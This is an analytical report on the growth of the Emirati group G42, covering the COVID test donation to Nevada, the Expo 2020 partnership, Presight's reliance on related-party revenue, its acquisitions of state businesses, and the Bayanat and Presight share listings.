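In April 2020, when coronavirus test kits were scarce in the United States, G42 helped arrange the UAE's donation of 250,000 kits to Nevada. The Associated Press' *US warned Nevada not to use Chinese COVID tests from UAE* cites a Los Angeles Times report that the donation was worth roughly $20 million and came from Mohamed bin Zayed, the crown prince. The UAE also proposed building a laboratory in Nevada similar to the one in Masdar City, according to the full AP report, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Nevada warned not to use Chinese COVID tests*.

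Nevada turned down the laboratory and never used the 250,000 kits. In October the Associated Press published emails that showed why, obtained from the governor's office through a public records request. On April 20 William Puff, a Homeland Security official at the American embassy in Abu Dhabi, had written that the embassy was worried about patient privacy and G42's relationship with BGI and the Chinese government. He said the State Department's guidance was to decline testing from G42. That same day, the governor's chief of staff told the hospital to stop using the tests and equipment.

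Puff also alleged that the tests were "closer to 60% accurate" than the 90% that G42 claimed, but offered no evidence. The privacy concern was more plausible. A swab contains the patient's DNA as well as any virus, so whoever keeps the samples could in principle sequence that DNA. But an American hospital could use the kits without sending anything to Abu Dhabi or Shenzhen. The proposed laboratory posed a greater risk, because G42 or BGI staff might have handled the samples or results there. American intelligence agencies had warned about such misuse in general but had given no public evidence that it had happened.

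Several of those involved disputed or played down parts of this account. BGI said that G42 had made the donation without its knowledge and that it had no access to patients' samples or data. The hospital said it had used 20,000 of G42's specimen collection kits and had left the test kits unused only because they did not fit its system. The State Department said it had not considered BGI's tests "a threat to safety", which is hard to reconcile with Puff's email unless it drew a distinction between the tests and the companies that would run them. G42 did not respond to the agency.

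G42's role is also less clear than the publicity suggested. A press release in May 2020 said that G42 had offered expertise and help with an "innovative genomic study" at the hospital. Jim Murren, who led the private task force that accepted the gift, told BuzzFeed News that G42 had only introduced him to the Emirati government and had no part in the laboratory in Las Vegas. He said that he had first talked to G42 about a genomic study, but nothing came of it. If Murren is right, G42 acted mainly as an intermediary for a state gift and gained publicity but probably no revenue.

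### Expo 2020 Dubai

Expo 2020, a world's fair that the pandemic delayed until October 2021, was the biggest public showcase for G42's computer vision. The anniversary article calls the company the fair's "premier AI partner" and credits its cameras and analytics with keeping more than 25 million visitors safe. Presight puts the number at 24 million. Neither source explains how the system worked, how long it kept visitors' images, or what happened to the images afterwards.

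The word "partner" does not specify the commercial terms. Companies often sponsor large events by paying the organisers or providing free services, so G42 may have received a fee, worked at cost or paid to be a partner. Presight's accounts provide a little evidence on this.

### Presight's revenue in 2021 and 2022

Shortly before Presight went public in March 2023, Bloomberg's *Mideast Spymaster Sheikh Tahnoon's AI Stocks Rely on Related-Party Sales* (2023) reported from the company's prospectus that nearly all of its revenue in 2021, and 82.3% in 2022, came from related parties. Presight's *Reports and consolidated financial statements*, audited by Deloitte, confirm both figures. The Presight group's parent company was formed only in December 2022, so the accounts combine the earlier results of the subsidiaries G42 transferred to it.

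| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $363.2 million | $422.6 million |
| Revenue from related parties | $362.6 million | $347.9 million |
| Related parties' share | 99.8% | 82.3% |
| Revenue from everyone else | $0.6 million | $74.7 million |
| Revenue from outside the UAE | $95.6 million | $86.4 million |

In accounting, a related party is a customer or supplier tied to a company by common ownership or control. Presight's related parties include other G42 companies, firms that Presight's directors control or strongly influence, and the government of Abu Dhabi. The government counts because it owns one of G42's shareholders. FAB Securities identifies this shareholder as Mubadala.

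Related parties accounted for 99.8% of Presight's revenue in 2021, but that share can't simply be treated as Abu Dhabi government spending. The table shows that $95.6 million came from outside the UAE, while customers who were not related parties accounted for only $0.6 million. At least $95 million of the foreign revenue must therefore have come from related parties. Most likely, G42 or a sister company signed contracts abroad and passed the work to Presight, though an Abu Dhabi state body could also have paid for projects in other countries.

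The organisers of Expo 2020 belonged to the government of Dubai, a different emirate, so they were presumably not a related party of Presight. If so, they could have paid Presight at most $0.6 million directly in 2021. If there was a larger fee for that year, it would have gone through G42 or another connected company.

Even so, Presight depended heavily on the state. According to the credit risk note in its accounts, the group "mainly deals with government entities as customers", and FAB Securities estimated the public sector's share of revenue at 90 to 95% in 2023. The fall in the related-party share in 2022 doesn't establish that this dependence was easing, because a federal ministry, a Dubai agency or a foreign government would all count as unrelated. The new revenue may not have been regular business either. Presight sold no hardware or software licences in 2021 but sold $76.7 million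 of them in 2022, close to the $74.7 million it earned from unrelated customers. It is unclear from the accounts whether these were the same sales.

Related parties also supplied about 95% of Presight's subcontracted work and project materials in 2022, up from 38% the year before. Presight made a net profit of $147.9 million in 2022, or 35% of revenue. But it sold to and bought from related parties at "mutually agreed rates", according to its accounts, so the margin is a poor guide to what it would have earned in open competition. At the end of 2022, customers owed Presight $60.8 million that was more than 90 days overdue. Related parties must have owed at least $58.5 million of this, because unrelated customers owed only $2.3 million in total.

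Presight named no customers and gave no contract values in its note on related parties. International accounting rules let a company linked to a government omit details of its dealings with that government and the entities it controls, and Presight used this exemption. The accounts therefore do not show what the pandemic work cost, whether any contract went to open tender, or how much of the money came from ministries rather than from other parts of G42.

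The accounts cover only Presight from 2021 onward, so they leave out G42's laboratories, the genome programme and AIQ. They show that the businesses that became Presight already had $110.1 million in retained earnings on January 1, 2021. Retained earnings are normally past profits that the owners have not taken out, but some of this sum may be assets transferred from other G42 companies, since Presight recorded a $114.9 million transfer under the same heading later that year. If most of it was profit, G42's data analytics business was making a lot of money by the end of 2020.

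## How did G42 become a holding company by early 2023?

G42 became a holding company mostly by taking over businesses that Emirati state bodies had built. A holding company exists to own shares in other companies. These subsidiaries employ most of the staff and sign the customer contracts, while the parent chooses their directors, moves money between them and can sell part of one without disturbing the others. G42 described itself as an "Artificial Intelligence and Cloud Computing company" in an April 2021 press release and as "a technology holding group" in its 2023 anniversary article.

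Five deals brought in most of the businesses and money.

| Agreed | What G42 gained | From whom | Was it a state body? | What G42 gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Bayanat, a mapping firm | Probably a state defence group | Probably | An undisclosed sum |
| November 2020 | Injazat (IT services) and Khazna (data centres) | Mubadala | Yes, Abu Dhabi | A minority stake in G42 |
| April 2021 | Reportedly about $800 million | Silver Lake | No | A minority stake in G42 |
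| October 2021 | More data centres | Etisalat | Yes, mostly federal | 40% of the enlarged Khazna |
| October 2022 | A share in Mubadala's hospitals and clinics | Mubadala | Yes, Abu Dhabi | A share in G42 Healthcare |

### Bayanat and the military maps

Bayanat produces maps, nautical charts and aerial surveys. It grew out of the UAE armed forces' Military Survey Department, which Mubadala turned into a commercial company in about 2010. The armed forces remained "our most important client", a spokesperson said in Gulf News' *Mubadala launches mapping and surveying firm*.

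Five years later Bayanat moved from Mubadala to Emirates Defence Industries Company, a new group of 16 military suppliers, according to Zawya's *EDIC adds five new defence services companies, announces senior management* (2015). Bayanat was then in the fourth year of a five-year contract with the armed forces' headquarters. Its chief executive still called it a "government organization" in the press release *Successfully concludes its fourth contractual year with the UAE Armed Forces* (Zawya, 2015).

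Sharma's *Artificial intelligence company Group 42 acquires Abu Dhabi-based Bayanat* reported the sale to G42 but gave neither the price nor the seller. Shortly before the sale, Abu Dhabi had combined 25 companies from Emirates Defence Industries and other defence groups into a new state-owned company, Edge, according to Shephard Media's *UAE looks for the Edge in Gulf defence market*. Bayanat may have briefly been part of Edge, or it may have been left out because G42 was about to buy it. In either case, the seller was probably a state defence company, since the firm with the army's maps is unlikely to have passed into private hands before G42 bought it.

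Xiao said the purchase gave G42 "high-quality geographical data" that would "nourish our algorithms". As with the ADNOC archives, the data may have been worth more to G42 than the business itself.

### Mubadala's two companies

In November 2020, G42 announced that Mubadala was transferring Injazat and Khazna, which it had spent about a decade building, to G42 in return for a minority stake. The deal did not require cash because G42 could pay with its own shares. Mubadala did not disclose the size of its stake, which would have shown how both sides valued Injazat and Khazna relative to G42.

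Cornwell reported for Reuters in *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42* that G42 executives said the company was privately owned but would not say by whom. The public, which ultimately owned Mubadala's stake, did not know who the other owners were, though Mubadala presumably did.

In GlobalData's *Mubadala taking minority stake of G42*, Jennifer Aguinaldo, an editor at the trade publication MEED, called the transfer "perhaps inevitable" because G42 needed the data centre capacity for the range of services it planned. That explains why G42 wanted the two companies, but not why Mubadala gave up control of them when it could have signed G42 as a customer.

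### Silver Lake's investment

Silver Lake was the only one of these partners that was neither Emirati nor state-owned. In April 2021 it announced a "substantial" investment but did not disclose the terms. The usual figure of about $800 million comes from a Wall Street Journal report that CSIS cites. Nobody has published the size of Silver Lake's stake, so this figure can't be used to calculate G42's value either.

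Silver Lake's investment gave G42 cash and a well-known American shareholder three years before Microsoft invested. Silver Lake said the proceeds would help G42 expand in the UAE and abroad, so at least some of the money went to the company rather than to its existing owners.

### The data centre merger with Etisalat

On October 20, 2021, G42 and the telecom company Etisalat agreed to merge their Emirati data centres under the Khazna name. The combined business would have twelve data centres and plans for 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Khazna's *Etisalat Group and G42 join forces* (2021). Etisalat, which renamed itself e& in 2022, received 40% of the merged company in exchange for its data centres, as Reddy later reported in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad. By June 2022 the company was running all twelve data centres, according to Al Bawaba's *G42 and e& Ink Deal* (2022).

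Khazna had built three data centres, according to S&P Global's *Khazna set to build out the largest AI-ready hyperscale facility in UAE* (2025). If those were all that G42 contributed, Etisalat supplied nine of the twelve data centres but received the smaller share. The number of sites is a crude measure of value, though, and Khazna's buildings may have been much larger.

Etisalat eventually sold its 40% stake in Khazna to G42 for $2.2 billion, of which $1.4 billion was profit, according to AGBI's *UAE telco e& earns $1.4bn from Khazna stake sale* (2025). By then the AI boom had greatly increased demand for data centres. The price was not an entirely independent valuation, because one of the new investors that joined Khazna at the time was MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoon heads.

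Unlike Mubadala, Etisalat belonged mainly to the federal government, so G42 was now drawing on assets outside Abu Dhabi's holdings. A federal investment authority took over the government's 60% stake in 2008, according to e&'s *Report and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2022*. According to the same accounts, e&'s chairman was Jassem Al Zaabi, the Abu Dhabi finance official on G42's board, and its directors included Mansoor Al Mansoori, Presight's chairman. Because the accounts are for 2022, they do not prove that both men were on Etisalat's board when it agreed to the merger.

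### China and Israel

Some of G42's earliest investments were in China. In 2019 it invested in HeyGears, a 3D printing company in Guangzhou, and Jollychic, an online retailer that sells mainly to the Middle East, according to The Wire China. Xiao is vice chairman of HeyGears. Neither company had much to do with analysing data for governments, so G42 was already acting partly as an investment company before it bought any of its large subsidiaries.

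G42 also opened subsidiaries in Shanghai and Beijing. Its chief investment officer, Zhang Xiaoping, runs both. Zhang had been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI firm that the United States sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly helping to monitor and repress Uyghurs. A Xiaoping Zhang, presumably the same person, was vice-chairman of Bayanat by the end of 2022. If so, a former executive of a sanctioned Chinese company helped oversee the firm that had made the Emirati army's maps. This may help explain the later American interest in G42's Chinese ties.

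In July 2020 G42 signed a memorandum with two state-owned Israeli arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, to research ways of fighting COVID-19. The UAE and Israel established diplomatic relations under the Abraham Accords that September, and G42 opened an office in Israel the same month. It says it was the first Emirati company to do so. After the accords it also formed a joint venture with Rafael. The July memorandum is better evidence of G42's political role than the office is, because an Emirati company could hardly have dealt openly with Israeli arms makers before the two countries had relations unless the UAE government approved.

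### Selling shares to the public

In October 2022, G42 began selling shares in its subsidiaries on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange. In TRENDS MENA's *G42 is leading listings of tech companies on ADX*, Al Mansoori called the listings "the latest stage in the march of our companies" and said they would help the companies attract more investment.

Bayanat, a mapping firm, was the first G42 business to sell shares to outside investors. G42 created a new parent company for it on September 28, 2022. The new company then issued 571 million shares at 1.10 dirhams each, according to Bayanat's *Reports and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2022*. The sale raised about $171 million, which went to Bayanat rather than G42 because the shares were new. G42 kept 77% of the company, GDN Online reported.

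Presight followed with its own IPO in March 2023. It was itself a holding company for 12 businesses, according to Nair's *Abu Dhabi's G42 to launch IPO for second subsidiary, presight.ai* (2023). The new shares equalled 32% of Presight's existing shares, the figure Nair gives, and 24.24% of the enlarged total, the figure in TRENDS MENA's *Presight to list on 27 Mar* (2023). Their sale raised $496 million for Presight.

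Demand for Presight's shares was high, though less extreme than the publicity implied. Derhally, in *Presight AI IPO*, reported $25.8 billion in bids and the company's statement that the offering was 136 times oversubscribed. The bids were about 52 times the $496 million on offer. The higher number is probably an average of separate ratios for small and professional investors. Investors also tend to request far more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction of their request.

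The Bayanat and Presight share sales both had cornerstone investors, which promise before a sale opens to buy shares and so reassure other investors. The National's *Bayanat IPO* (2022) names two for Bayanat, Silver Lake and IHC. IHC was also the main investor in Presight's sale, and said it took 15% of the offering.

Tahnoon chaired both IHC and G42, and his Royal Group indirectly held most of IHC. When IHC bought Presight's shares, money moved from one of his companies to another, so the purchase is much weaker evidence that the shares were worth the price than a purchase by an independent fund would be.

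The price still mattered, because each company had other shareholders. IHC's 15% would have cost about $74 million and been worth about $181 million after Presight's shares rose 143% on their first day of trading. In effect, IHC's shareholders gained at the expense of G42's, including Mubadala and Silver Lake, because Presight had issued its shares for less than investors were willing to pay. But every other buyer got the same bargain, and new shares often jump on their first day. Presight also didn't need IHC's money, since the reported bids came to many times the amount on offer.

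The listings also gave G42's remaining shares a market price. Just before Presight's share sale, Bayanat's shares traded at 3.76 dirhams, more than three times its offer price, which made G42's remaining stake worth about $2 billion. At the start of 2021, a year after G42 bought the firm, Bayanat had net assets of $25 million on its books.

### M42 and the 22,000 staff

In October 2022 G42 and Mubadala agreed to merge G42 Healthcare with Mubadala Health, and they launched the combined company as M42 in April 2023. G42 contributed its laboratories and genome work, while Mubadala contributed hospitals and clinics, including the Abu Dhabi branches of Moorfields Eye Hospital and the Imperial College London Diabetes Centre. G42 says M42 "quickly became the largest healthcare company in the Middle East".

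M42 probably accounts for most of G42's growth from 30 people to more than 22,000 in five years. M42 has since grown to more than 20,000 employees, and the whole group had about 25,000 in 2024. That leaves roughly 5,000 at most for Presight, Khazna, Injazat, Bayanat and the rest of the group. If those businesses were no larger in 2023, M42 must have employed at least 17,000 of the 22,000, or 77%.

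This estimate needs adjusting in both directions. M42 included perhaps one or two thousand people whom G42 Healthcare had hired itself, while some of the 5,000 outside M42 had arrived with Injazat, Khazna and Bayanat. Bayanat's share was small, as it had only about 300 employees in late 2023, according to Middle East AI News' *Bayanat, Yahsat merger to create AI spacetech powerhouse* (2023). A reasonable guess is that mergers and acquisitions brought in about three-quarters of the 22,000 and that G42 hired around 5,000 people itself. Some of the acquired staff may not have come from the state, as M42's more than 480 clinics in 26 countries suggest that it also bought businesses abroad.

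G42 probably had fewer than 7,000 employees in March 2023, before M42 existed. Hiring 5,000 people in five years is still fast growth, but the company's comparison of 30 employees with 22,000 makes a single merger at the end look like five years of steady expansion.

### Commercial success or regrouped state assets?

G42 may have grown as a successful technology company that made good acquisitions, or because the government gathered its technology assets under one trusted chairman. Several facts support the commercial explanation. Silver Lake invested a large sum, then invested again when Bayanat listed. Bayanat's revenue more than doubled in 2022, from $99.8 million to $214.7 million, and its profit rose to $55.1 million. G42 also expanded what its acquired businesses did. Bayanat, whose earlier work included military surveying, has run driverless taxi trials in Abu Dhabi since 2021.

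Bayanat's growth came from customers with ties to its owners. These related parties provided all of its revenue in 2022 and all but $30,000 in 2021. According to its accounts, Bayanat started some projects for the government and other related parties on the basis of a letter, before anyone had signed a contract. At the end of 2022, it had not yet billed for $24 million of such work it had done. In 2021, a related company also cancelled $18 million that Bayanat owed it. Like Presight, Bayanat probably faced little open competition. Silver Lake may have invested for that very reason, since a company favoured by the state can be an excellent investment.

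The regrouping theory therefore explains better where G42's businesses came from. Three of the four deals that brought in businesses were with state-controlled companies, and the fourth, for Bayanat, probably was too. But the state gave up control of Injazat and Khazna, so "regrouping" is not quite accurate. Both had belonged to Mubadala, a state fund. After 2020 they belonged to G42, in which Mubadala was a minority shareholder and Tahnoon, one of the state's most senior officials, held a majority through his holding vehicle by June 2022 at the latest. Whether the state also lost money depends on the size of the stake that Mubadala received in return.
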